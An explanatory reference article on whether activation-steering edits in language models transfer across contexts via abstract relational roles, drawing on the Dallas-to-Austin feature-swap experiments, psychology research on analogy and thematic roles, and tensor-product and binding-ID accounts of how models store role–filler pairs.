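# Do steering interventions transfer across contexts through abstract relational roles?

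## What happens when one concept is swapped for another inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can overwrite while the model runs. These edits, called steering interventions, change the output without changing the prompt or retraining the model. For example, if a researcher replaces the model's representation of Texas with its representation of California, the model completes a sentence about the capital of Texas with "Sacramento".

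An edit built in one context transfers if it has the corresponding effect in another. Some edits transfer unchanged, some transfer only at greater strength, and others fail to transfer. One possible explanation is that a model handles a concept through the abstract role it plays, such as "the place whose capital is wanted", so an edit transfers wherever the same role comes up. The experiment that made this idea plausible used a single sentence about Dallas.

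### Activations and edits

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. A transformer keeps one vector for each token, and every layer reads that vector and adds its own output to it. This running total is called the residual stream. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers. Its activations can be pictured as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, where each cell holds a vector of 2,560 numbers. Parts of the network called attention heads carry information from one column to another, while other parts, called MLPs, work within a column.

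Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, describe a viewer for this grid and give formulas for the usual edits. Let h be the vector in one cell. Steering adds a direction v to it:

h becomes h + αv

The multiplier α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept. The direction v can be, for example, the difference between the activations from two prompts.

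Patching replaces the whole cell with the cell at the same position in another run. For example, when a list of questions and answers ends with France, Gemma completes it with Paris. If the researcher pastes in the cell from the same list ending with Japan, Gemma answers Tokyo. This worked for 99% of pairs in Zahedi and colleagues' test on country capitals.

A swap is more selective. It removes one concept's share of the vector and inserts another's:

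h becomes h − (h·d₁)d₁ + s|h·d₁|d₂

Here d₁ and d₂ are directions of length one for the old and new concepts. The product h·d₁ measures how much of the old concept the cell holds. The edit subtracts that amount, adds s times as much of the new concept, and leaves the rest of the cell unchanged. At s = 2, swapping one country for another produced the new country's capital for 73% of pairs, although it moved the cell by only 1–5% of its length. Unlike a swap, a patch copies everything the model had computed at that token in the other run, which may include the answer.

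A swap needs a direction for each concept, and there are several ways to find one. Zahedi and colleagues used the J-lens, which assigns each vocabulary word a direction that measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to say that word now or later. The Dallas experiment used features. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reproduce the output of a model's MLPs using many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. For example, one feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might raise the probability of the word "Austin".

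### Relations, roles and fillers

A relation is a link that can hold between many pairs of things. For example, "capital of" links Austin to Texas and Paris to France. A role is a position in a relation or situation, such as the place whose capital completes the sentence. The filler is whatever occupies the role, which is Texas in the Dallas sentence. Category fit is how typical a filler is of the things that usually occupy the role. In a sentence about the capital of a state, Georgia fits well and the Byzantine Empire fits badly.

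A sentence can have roles without the model having anything that corresponds to them. There are hints that models register at least some relational structure. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the Dallas sentence through another small Google model, Gemma-2 2B, and finds some signals that respond to patterns of the form "X containing Y". But a signal that responds to a pattern of words is much more limited than a role that any place could fill.

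### The Dallas experiment

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", to which it assigns a probability of 98%. A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might go directly from Dallas to Austin because the two names appeared together so often in its training data.

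To find out, Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a map of which features were active on the sentence and how much each contributed to the others and to the output. They sorted the features into clusters by hand. The "capital" cluster, for example, held features that respond to the English word and others that respond to words for a capital city in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The "Texas" cluster held features for various Texan subjects, but none specific to Dallas or Austin.

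In the graph, features for Dallas, with some help from features for the word "state", activate the Texas features. The "capital" features activate a cluster labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals in general more likely as outputs. The Texas and "say a capital" features together make Austin more likely, partly through another cluster labelled "say Austin" and partly by acting on the output directly. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to "say Austin", so the model uses both a two-step route and a memorised one.

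An attribution graph describes a substitute network made of features, which only approximates Claude, so Lindsey and colleagues intervened on Claude itself. They inhibited one cluster at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal value. Inhibiting the Dallas features lowered the Texas and "say Austin" features and left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model then produced other state capitals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. Inhibiting the "capital" features lowered "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. When they inhibited the "say a capital" cluster itself, the model continued with words that are not capitals.

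If the model reaches its answer through Texas, replacing Texas with another state should change the capital it gives. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues first ran the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas, and found a graph of the same shape with California in place of Texas. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland run. The model answered Sacramento with a probability of 97%.

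They did the same with four more places, each time holding the Texas features at −2 times their normal activation. The table lists the strengths of the injected features, presumably as multiples of their activation in the sentence they came from.

| Injected features | Sentence that supplied them | Strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | state containing Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
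| Georgia | state containing Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | province containing Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | country containing Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | empire containing Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

These results are striking, and Lindsey and colleagues took the good precaution of fixing their labels and clusters before they measured the effects of any intervention. But they picked this sentence because the method worked on it, and they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. In their edits, they also held attention patterns fixed and clamped the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. This guarantees some of the internal effects that the graph predicts, so they put most weight on changes in the model's answers.

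The two-step route has since been found in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, using its ordinary neurons instead of learned features. Of the 257 neurons that mattered for the Dallas question, 23 with clear descriptions fell into the same six clusters that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Suppressing the Texas neurons again led the model to name the capitals of other states. Arora, Wu and colleagues later recovered the circuit with an automated pipeline in *ADAG* (2026), which somewhat reduces the concern that the clusters mainly reflect the judgment of the person sorting them.

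In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) extended the original experiment to a larger scale. They took one city from each of the 50 US states and tested every ordered pair, 2,450 swaps, on Gemma-2-2B. Their edits changed the answer to the intended capital for 72.8% of pairs. Editing the same number of random features from the same layers did so for 0.7%. The 72.8% is a best case, because for each pair they tried seven combinations of features and searched for a strength that worked. But they also ran a search for the random features, so the gap is real.

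### Why did some places need more force?

The three places in the table that are not US states needed four times the strength of the two that are. Lindsey and colleagues noticed this and suggested that such features "may 'fit' less naturally into the circuit mechanisms" already active in the sentence. This observation ties steering to roles. It suggests that the Dallas sentence sets up a role for a US state, that the model can put an empire in that role if steered strongly enough, and that the extra strength needed measures how poorly the empire fits. Psychologists who study analogy have long examined what happens when people put something unusual into a familiar role.

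The observation, however, was a two-sentence aside based on five places, tested in one sentence on one model. The published results cover only two strengths, 2× and 8×, and don't include China at 3× or California at 8×. Readers therefore can't tell how strong the intervention had to be for each place, or draw a curve of effect against strength.

A cluster might also need a bigger multiplier for reasons unrelated to how well its concept fits. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven", and report that features which were not active on a prompt often need activations well above their typical level to have an effect. The strength a cluster needs depends on how many features it contains and how strongly these connect to the rest of the model. In one of their other examples, inhibiting a cluster with a single feature had little effect at −1 and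 a visible one at −5. If the method caught fewer of Claude's features for British Columbia than for California, British Columbia would need a bigger multiplier however well it fitted. *Circuit Tracing* also reports that its interventions are usually tried at several layers and that the layer with the largest effect is kept, which makes strengths even harder to compare between places.

Another rival explanation is that a swap works more easily when the model already gives the new answer a high probability. Once Dallas was removed, Sacramento was already one of the model's top two answers, with nothing Californian injected. Victoria and Constantinople started much lower. The swaps between US states suggest that this starting probability matters. Birardi and Paulo found that Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska barely worked as targets, although they are US states just as Texas is.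 Their explanation is that the model gives the capitals of these states a low probability to begin with. If that is right, ease of steering can vary a great deal among places that fit the category equally well, so a test of fit has to compare places whose capitals start out equally likely.

### Three explanations of a successful swap

Even if the aside about fit turns out to be correct, the Sacramento result has more than one possible explanation.

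The explanation that makes the experiment interesting is *role reading*. On this account, the model represents the answer as the capital of some place, and later layers apply "capital of" to whatever place fills that role. The edit changes the place, and the later layers then compute the new place's capital in the usual way.

The alternative is a *carried answer*. Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from a run in which the model was about to say Sacramento. If some of these features already promote the word "Sacramento", injecting them supplies the answer directly, and the model doesn't need to look up the capital. This is a realistic worry because separating features for a state from features for its capital takes judgement. For example, one feature in the original graph responds to landmarks in central Texas, but it went into the "say Austin" cluster rather than the "Texas"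 cluster because its most relevant effect on this sentence was to promote the word "Austin". Birardi and Paulo's success rate doesn't rule out a carried answer either, because their edits could use features for the city, the state or the capital itself, and their total counts a swap as successful whichever kind of feature it used.

Another possible explanation is a *general push*, in which the edit steers the model away from Texas and makes all words connected with California more likely, whatever the sentence is about. The question still calls for a capital, so Sacramento is the Californian word that fits. In the inhibition test, turning down Dallas was enough to bring Sacramento to 33%. Constantinople is better evidence than Sacramento here, because disruption alone would be unlikely to produce it.

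All of the swaps above used sentences whose answer is a capital. The three explanations predict the same results for these sentences, but different results when the same edit is applied to a question about something else.

| Sentence | Unedited answer | Role reading | Carried answer | General push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | Austin | Sacramento | Sacramento | Sacramento |
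| The largest city in the state containing Dallas is | Houston | Los Angeles | Sacramento | a Californian word, with little regard to the question |
| The opposite of "small" is | big | big | Sacramento, if the edit is strong enough | Californian words become likelier |

Zahedi and colleagues repeated the Texas-to-California swap on Gemma-3-4B with J-lens directions, which come from the word "California" rather than from a run about Oakland. At the token "Dallas", these swaps produced the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs of US states, about as often as patching in the whole cell. Random edits never succeeded, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the result. Swapping the city, Dallas for Oakland, worked for only 65%, which fits the view that later steps use the state rather than the city.

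They also tried the swap at the last token of the sentence, where the J-lens can read "Texas" just as well. There it gave the new capital for at most 8% of pairs, and on the Dallas question the model output "California". This is evidence against the vector carrying the answer, at least for this kind of edit, because a vector that already contained Sacramento should have produced it at the last token too. The vector seems to carry the state, and the capital appears only if the edit comes early enough for the rest of the model to work on it. The original edit on Claude used different directions, so the result does not settle what those carried. Since the sentence still called for a capital, the result also does not show whether the model used the role in the question or would have moved from California to Sacramento regardless of the question.

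A general push is harder to rule out than the table suggests. In the original graph, the effects of the Texas features and the "say a capital" features simply add up in favour of Austin. If an edit raises everything Californian and the question raises the names of large cities, Los Angeles could become the top answer without roles being involved. Sentences with two places allow a stricter test. In "The state containing Dallas is larger than the state containing Chicago, whose capital is", the right answer is Springfield. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" changes a state whose capital the sentence doesn't ask for. If the model uses fillers according to their roles, the answer should stay Springfield, whereas a general push should move it towards Sacramento.

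## What does research on analogy say about putting something new into a familiar role?

The sentence about Texas and Illinois tests whether a model keeps track of which state is in which role. People also have to keep track of roles when they follow an analogy. If a teacher says that an atom is like the solar system, students have to put the nucleus in the sun's role and the electrons in the planets' roles, and then work out what follows. Psychologists have run experiments on when people manage this. A language model may work quite differently from a person, so these experiments can't establish how steering works. But they suggest which edits should transfer if models handle roles somewhat as people do, and related mathematics gives the extra force an edit should need when roles don't match.

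### Which parts of a situation carry over?

Much of the later research builds on the theory Gentner proposed in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She describes a situation as a set of objects with attributes and relations. An attribute belongs to a single object (the sun is yellow), while a relation connects two or more. Higher-order relations link other relations, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve.

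To interpret "an atom is like the solar system", a person pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. The person drops attributes, such as the sun being yellow, but keeps the relations and substitutes the new objects into them, so "the planet revolves around the sun" becomes "the electron revolves around the nucleus".

People also don't carry over every relation. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but people carry over only the difference in mass. Gentner explains this by systematicity, the principle that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction, distance and revolution depend on one another. If the planet were more massive, the sun would revolve around it. Temperature is not part of that system. Clement and Gentner tested the principle in *Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping* by asking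 people to predict new facts about the less familiar situation. People chose facts that followed from a causal system shared by both situations over equally plausible facts that matched only in isolation.

The theory separates comparisons that people might otherwise lump together as "similar":

| Comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Gentner's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | many | many | Another star system is like our solar system |
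| Analogy | few | many | The atom is like our solar system |
| Mere appearance | many | few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | few | few | Coffee is like the solar system |

Later versions of the theory require each object to pair with at most one object on the other side. The 1983 paper mentions this only in a footnote, as something true of most explanatory analogies, with exceptions. Relations take priority in determining what an analogy means, but people don't necessarily match them first. Gentner assumes for simplicity that people pair the objects before carrying over the relations, though she notes that the order varies and that people can use matching relations to work out which objects correspond.

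If the theory applies to steering, an edit should transfer more easily to a sentence that shares a relation with the original than to one that shares only its wording. Suppose a researcher builds a Texas-to-California edit on "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The edit should transfer more easily to "Texas is governed from the city of", which has few words in common with the original but is also completed by the state's capital, than to "The first letter of the state containing Dallas is", which has many words in common with it but is completed by a letter.

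### Having an analogy and using it

The best-known experiments on analogy use a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor has a ray that can destroy a patient's stomach tumour. At full strength the ray also destroys the healthy tissue it passes through, and at low strength it harms neither tissue nor tumour. One good solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength is destructive only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants found this solution, both with prompting.

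In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups down many roads to arrive together. The task was to work out how a doctor could use rays to destroy a tumor without harming the healthy tissue around it. All 10 people who had the story in front of them and were told to use it proposed aiming weak rays at the tumor from several directions. None of the 10 people without a story did.

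Fewer people solved the problem when they had to see the connection for themselves. Gick and Holyoak asked participants to memorise three stories, including the one about the general, as if for a memory test, and then gave them the ray problem. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 solved it. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did, and two of those three gave partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups recalled about the same amount of the general's story, so forgetting can't explain the gap. Summarising Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 experiments, Pedone et al. (2001) report that about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% with a story, and roughly another 50% after a hint.

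Comparing examples helps people apply them to a new problem. In the 1983 experiments, people who described what two such stories had in common did better than people who read one. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether comparing two stories helps more than just reading them, and then added a delay and a change of setting. The table gives the share of people who found the converging-rays solution. Each group had between 12 and 35 people, so the percentages are rough.

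| Preparation | Without a hint | In total, with a hint | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One story, memorised with two unrelated ones | 20% | 92% (a separate group) | Gick and Holyoak |
| One story, memorised alone | 41% | 76% | Gick and Holyoak |
| Two stories, not compared | 16% | 74% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| Two stories, compared | 47% | 68% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
| Two stories, compared, 30 minutes earlier | 11% | 71% | Catrambone and Holyoak |
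| Two stories, compared, a week earlier | 7% | 47% | Catrambone and Holyoak |

After people spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire, having compared the stories no longer helped them solve the problem without a hint, though most could still use the stories once they got one. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak got people to transfer the solution without a hint after a week, but only by using three stories, detailed questions about them, and a new wording of the ray problem that drew attention to a feature it shared with the stories.

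Researchers have often concluded from such results that people remember earlier cases by their surface features and overlook cases that share only relations. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) lists this among the generalisations from the early work and notes that others later disputed it. The dispute matters less for steering, because the researcher puts the new content directly into the model's activations and the model doesn't have to remember an earlier case. A closer parallel to steering is the gap between having knowledge and applying it.

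People may see how two problems correspond and still fail to use the correspondence. Novick and Holyoak (1991) studied students who solved mathematical word problems with the help of a worked example. Matching the parts of the example to those of the new problem was not enough for success, and adapting the solution procedure was a separate major difficulty. One of Gick and Holyoak's participants had this difficulty with a version of the story in which the general tunnels under the mines. The participant saw that the healthy tissue corresponded to the mines, but mines lie near the surface, while healthy tissue surrounds the tumour on every side, so there was no way to reach the tumour by going under the tissue.

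### How alike do two situations have to be?

Gick and Holyoak also tested a story that resembles the attack story on the surface but poses a different problem. In this version, the general has to stage a parade that the whole country can see. The setting is nearly the same, and the description of how he divides his army is almost word for word identical, but he is no longer attacking anything, and the troops' arrival at the fortress is incidental. People were told to use whichever story they received. Of those with the attack story, 76% found the converging-rays solution, compared with 49% of those with the parade story and 8% of those with no story.

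The gap between 76% and 49% supports Gentner's emphasis on relations, because the two stories are so similar on the surface. The gap between 49% and 8% suggests that a partial match still helps a lot. Transfer seems to come in degrees, at least across a group. Each person either finds the solution or doesn't, so we can't tell from these figures whether the difficulty rose gradually for each individual.

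Whether two roles match depends on how loosely one describes the situations. The army in the story corresponds to the rays in the ray problem if both are described as a strong force that can't go straight to its target. In a more detailed description their roles differ, because the mines would destroy the army, whereas the rays would themselves destroy the tissue. Gick and Holyoak suggest that the best level of description for solving a problem is the one that makes the two situations correspond most closely.

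The same freedom could make a theory of steering too easy to defend. If an edit works in a new sentence, a researcher can always find a description under which the two sentences share a role, and if it fails, a finer description under which they don't. Anyone who wants to predict transfer from shared roles therefore has to settle on a description of the roles before trying the edit.

### When a familiar thing changes parts

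The new fillers so far have been neutral, but a filler can also have a history in a different role. Gentner and Toupin (1985) tested the effect of that history in *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*. They asked 72 children to act out short stories with toy animals, then to act out the same stories with new animals.

In one story, a jealous cat tells its friend, a walrus, never to play with anyone else. While the cat is away, a seagull comes to play with the walrus. The cat returns, jumps angrily into the seagull's wagon and rolls down a hill, and the seagull saves the cat. The story is then retold with a seal as the jealous animal, a penguin as its friend and a dog as the visitor. The seal looks like the walrus, the penguin like the seagull and the dog like the cat, so each new animal resembles an old one that had a different role. Gentner and Toupin call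 this cross-mapping.

They compared the cross-mapped retellings with ones in which each new animal resembled the old animal in the same part, and with ones in which the new animals resembled none of the old ones. Children of all ages did best when the resemblance matched the part, worse when there was no resemblance, and worst when the resemblance conflicted with the part. Because children did worse with cross-mapped animals than with dissimilar ones, the difficulty came from resemblance to the wrong characters as well as the loss of a helpful resemblance.

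Half the children heard versions with a connected plot, in which the cat was jealous and the story ended with a moral about jealousy. The other half heard the same events, but the cat was strong and there was no moral. The connected versions helped children aged eight to ten, but significantly only in the cross-mapped condition. Some of these children caught their own mistakes by thinking about the plot. One said, "No, wait, it's the greedy one who got stuck in the well". Children aged about four to six showed no significant benefit. However, the difference between the age groups was not significant, so the younger children may also have benefited, by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

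The children had difficulty moving the plot to the new characters, and poor memory for the story doesn't explain that well. Every child had just acted out the original story correctly, and nearly all did so again when each new animal looked like the one that had played the same part.

### What makes a good filler?

Arthur Markman and Hunt Stilwell's *Role-Governed Categories* (2001) distinguishes categories such as birds, whose members share features, from what it calls role-governed categories, such as guests or barriers, whose members play the same part in some relation. A wall, a river and a law can all be barriers, although they look nothing alike. "Place whose capital is wanted" is a role-governed category, and anything with a capital can belong to it.

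Category fit can mean either meeting a role's condition or being a typical filler of the role. The Byzantine Empire is an atypical filler, but it had a capital, so it meets the condition as fully as California does. If steering a model to put the Byzantine Empire in the role takes a stronger intervention, then either the model represents a narrower role than "place with a capital", or typical fillers are easier to insert even though the role doesn't require typicality.

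People respond faster to typical fillers of a role. Ferretti, McRae and Hatherell (2001), in *Integrating Verbs, Situation Schemas, and Thematic Role Concepts*, showed people a verb and then measured how quickly they responded to a noun. A verb such as "arresting" sped up responses to typical doers of the action, such as "cop", and to typical targets, such as "crook". In a further experiment, the grammar of an unfinished sentence indicated which role came next. "She arrested the" sped up responses to "crook" but not "cop", and "She was arrested by the" did the reverse. So what people know about typical fillers is specific to a role as well as to a verb.

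Readers also have trouble when a filler is typical of the wrong role. McRae, Spivey-Knowlton and Tanenhaus (1998), in *Modeling the Influence of Thematic Fit*, used sentences that begin like "The cop arrested by the detective". Until readers reach "by", they can take the cop to be the one making the arrest. Cops usually make arrests, so readers lean towards that interpretation and slow down when it turns out to be wrong. They have less to revise with "The crook arrested by the detective". This is a small-scale form of cross-mapping, because the filler's usual role competes with its actual one. The study used ratings of how typical each noun was of each role, so the results also give some support to the idea that fit is a matter of degree.

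Whether something fits a role can depend on a single property. Duncker found that more people thought of the converging solution when the problem mentioned "particles" instead of "rays". Gick and Holyoak's explanation is that the solution requires something divisible, and people think of particles as divisible more readily than they do rays. A general measure of similarity would probably miss this.

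The filler can even change which relation people apply. Bassok, Chase and Martin (1998), in *Adding Apples and Oranges*, asked students to make up arithmetic problems about pairs of things. Students tended to write addition problems about tulips and daffodils, which are both flowers, and division problems about tulips and vases, where one goes inside the other. Either operation is arithmetically possible with either pair, but the students tended to choose the one that suited how the things are usually related.

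This challenges the assumption that a swap changes only the filler and leaves the relation alone. If language models behave like Bassok's students, inserting an unusual filler might also change the question the model is answering. A wrong answer after a swap would then have at least two possible causes, so a researcher would need to check separately whether the swap inserted the new filler and whether it preserved the old relation.

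### Storing a role and its filler in one vector

None of these studies says how a list of numbers could record which thing is in which role. Simply adding the vectors for the things won't do. Texas plus Illinois is the same sum whichever state is the larger one. Paul Smolensky (1990) offered a solution in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems*. Give each role a vector r and each filler a vector f. Multiply every number in the role vector by every number in the filler vector, which produces a grid of numbers written r ⊗ f. Then add up the grids for all the roles:

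T = Σ rᵢ ⊗ fᵢ

"Texas is larger than Illinois" can be represented with the filler vectors Texas = (1, 0, 0), Illinois = (0, 1, 0) and California = (0, 0, 1), and the role vectors larger = (1, 0) and smaller = (0, 1). The grid for "larger ⊗ Texas" has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The grid for "smaller ⊗ Illinois" has the rows (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their sum T has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Swapping the states swaps the rows of T, so "Illinois is larger than Texas" gets a different representation.

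Multiplying each row of T by the matching number in a role vector and adding the results gives whatever fills that role. For "larger", this is 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 0 × (0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0), which is Texas. For "smaller", it gives Illinois. The grid can be laid out as one long vector, so a model's residual stream could in principle hold it. Gemma-3-4B's vectors have 2,560 numbers, which is enough for role vectors of 40 numbers and filler vectors of 64.

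Reading a role returns only its own filler because the two role vectors are at right angles. Suppose instead that smaller = (0.5, 0.87), which also has length one but overlaps with larger = (1, 0). The overlap is their dot product, r₁·r₂ = 0.5. Now T has the rows (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.87, 0), and reading "larger" gives (1, 0.5, 0), which is Texas plus half of Illinois. Reading either role now also returns the other role's filler, in proportion to the overlap.

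### What happens to an edit built for a different role?

Smolensky was not writing about steering. The following application of his scheme is this reference's own derivation.

Suppose a researcher builds an edit on a question about a state's capital and then tries it on a question about a state's largest city. Let r₁ be the role "place whose capital is wanted" and r₂ the role "place whose largest city is wanted", both of length one. The edit replaces Texas with California in the first role, so at strength α it adds

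α r₁ ⊗ (California − Texas)

The new question has Texas in the second role, so its representation is r₂ ⊗ Texas. If the model reads the edited representation through r₂, it gets

Texas + α(r₁·r₂)(California − Texas)

The edit is multiplied by the overlap between the roles. If the overlap is 0.5, an edit of strength 1 produces half Texas and half California, and an edit of strength 2 produces California. If the overlap is 0, the result is Texas at any strength.

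| Overlap between the roles | Share of the edit that arrives | Strength needed for a full swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of it | 1 |
| 0.5 | half | 2 |
| 0.25 | a quarter | 4 |
| 0 | none | no strength is enough |

This reproduces every outcome that a theory of transfer has to explain. It also implies that if the same sentence contains both roles, doubling the steering strength to complete the swap in r₂ overshoots in r₁.

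The derivation depends on how the model reads its own representations. Smolensky showed that if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others, a system can read each role without interference from the rest by using different vectors for reading than for writing. In the example with the overlapping roles, the reading vector (1, −0.58) recovers Texas from the "larger" role without picking up any of Illinois. In a model that reads this way, an edit built for one role would not affect what is read from another, even if the two role vectors overlap heavily. Researchers would therefore need to measure how later layers respond to an edit as well as how similar the role vectors are. Transformers also rescale their vectors between layers, so the exact factor of two is unlikely to hold, though a smaller overlap should still require a stronger edit.

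In this algebra, an unusual filler is no harder to put into a role than a typical one, so the Byzantine Empire should fit as easily as California. If the empire needs a stronger edit, the algebra allows only one explanation, which is that the edit came from a different role. That could apply to the Dallas swap, where the vector for the empire came from a question about an empire, not a state. Building the edits for typical and unusual fillers from sentences with exactly the same role would separate the effect of an unusual filler from that of a mismatched role. If the unusual fillers still needed stronger edits, a difference between roles couldn't be the reason.

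### Keeping fillers apart by timing

Smolensky's scheme represents a filler differently depending on its role, while other schemes represent it the same way in every role. *LISA* (Hummel and Holyoak, 1996) describes a computer model of analogy that connects roles and fillers by timing. When the model represents "Texas is larger than Illinois", the units for Texas become active at the same moments as the units for the larger thing, and the units for Illinois become active at other moments, together with the units for the smaller thing. The model uses the same units for Texas whichever role it plays.

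Here, by contrast, changing the pattern for Texas into the pattern for California would change the filler equally strongly in every role, with no loss from overlap. To change it in only one role, a researcher would have to make the edit while that role is active.

Transformers don't have units that take turns in this way, but their separate vectors for each token could do a similar job. A model might store plain "Texas" at one token and plain "Illinois" at another, and use attention to retrieve whichever one the question requires. An edit to the Texas vector would then work for any question that retrieves it, and the role affected would depend on which token the researcher edits. If a filler edit transfers across roles at constant strength, that would favour a scheme like this over one that multiplies roles and fillers together. It would not show that the model lacks a representation of roles,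 since the model must still select which token to retrieve.

### Five predictions for steering

1. Shared relations help an edit transfer more than shared wording does. To test this, researchers would build an edit on one sentence and try it on a second sentence with the same relation in different words, and on a third with similar words and a different relation. The prediction is wrong if edits work as well or better on the third sentence.

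2. The worse a filler fits the usual category for a role, the more strength the edit needs, and the cost rises by degrees. The prediction is wrong if the extra cost disappears once the answers start out equally likely and the edits capture each concept equally well. It is also wrong if the cost jumps at the edge of the category, so that all US states are equally easy and everything else is equally hard.

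3. A filler with a strong tie to another role in the same situation is harder to insert. For example, "doctor" should be harder to put in the role of the person receiving treatment than "lawyer", even if doctors and lawyers fall ill equally often, and the errors should treat the doctor as the one giving treatment. The prediction is wrong if fillers of the two kinds need the same strength and produce the same errors.

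4. A model can encode a relation without applying it. An intervention might make "capital of" clearly detectable in the activations while the model goes on answering some other question, much as people could recall the general's story and not use it. The prediction is wrong if encoding and use always rise and fall together, so that no intervention changes one without a corresponding change in the other.

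5. A filler edit works in every role at the same strength only if the model's code for the filler is not tied to one role. Researchers would need to establish by some other method how the model stores the same filler in different roles, and then compare the strengths. The prediction is wrong if an edit built in one role works equally well in all the others even though the model stores and reads the filler differently in each.

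## Do language models represent a role apart from what fills it?

To use roles, a model has to record which thing fills which role. The simplest case is tracking which attribute goes with which entity. If a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model should output "Paris" as Alice's city and "Bangkok" as Bob's. It can't have memorised this pairing during training, so the pairing must be somewhere in its activations.

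### Labels for pairs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair a label, which they call a binding ID. "Alice" and "France" get one label, and "Bob" and "Thailand" get another. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's label. On this account, the model attaches a label by simple addition:

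vector at "France" = France + b₁

vector at "Thailand" = Thailand + b₂

Addition is enough here because each country has its own token and its own vector.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the labels without changing the countries. They estimated the difference b₂ − b₁ from 500 samples, added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. LLaMA-30B then matched Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Its accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they swapped the people's labels too, the labels matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

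The labels also transferred between tasks. In prompts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt removed the labels, which reduced accuracy to about chance, and then added labels from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with labels from a task about fruit, 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47% with labels from a task about biographies, compared with 88% with labels from the country task itself. So the labels seem largely, though not completely, independent of what they are attached to.

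But a label of this kind carries less information than a role, because it marks France as belonging with Alice without recording that she lives there. If Alice lived in France and came from Thailand, both countries would belong with her, and the model would need more information to represent which one she lives in. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model didn't use these labels.

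### Three ways to find the answer

Binding IDs worked well in prompts with two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. For example, a prompt might list "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and end with a question about what Tim loves.

- The *positional* mechanism finds that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the drink or food from the fourth pair.
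- The *lexical* mechanism uses the name itself and retrieves whatever is paired with "Tim".
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer to "tea" that earlier layers have already found. Later layers follow the pointer to the word "tea" in the list and copy it.

All three give "tea", so we can't tell from the model's ordinary answer which one it used. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a second prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They then patched the vector at the last token of this prompt into the run on the first prompt.

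| What the patched vector carries | How the model uses it in the first list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "second pair" (positional) | retrieves from the second pair | jam |
| "Ann" (lexical) | retrieves what Ann loves | ale |
| a pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | finds "pie" and copies it | pie |
| nothing the model uses | answers the original question | tea |

In the third row, the vector might just have carried the answer, because "pie" was also the answer to the second prompt. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which was not in the first list. A vector that already contained the answer should have made the model say "cod". The model did say "cod" when they patched a layer at which it had already retrieved its answer, but not when they patched one layer earlier. At the earlier layer, then, the vector held a pointer, which the model could not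 use because the first list did not contain the word it pointed to.

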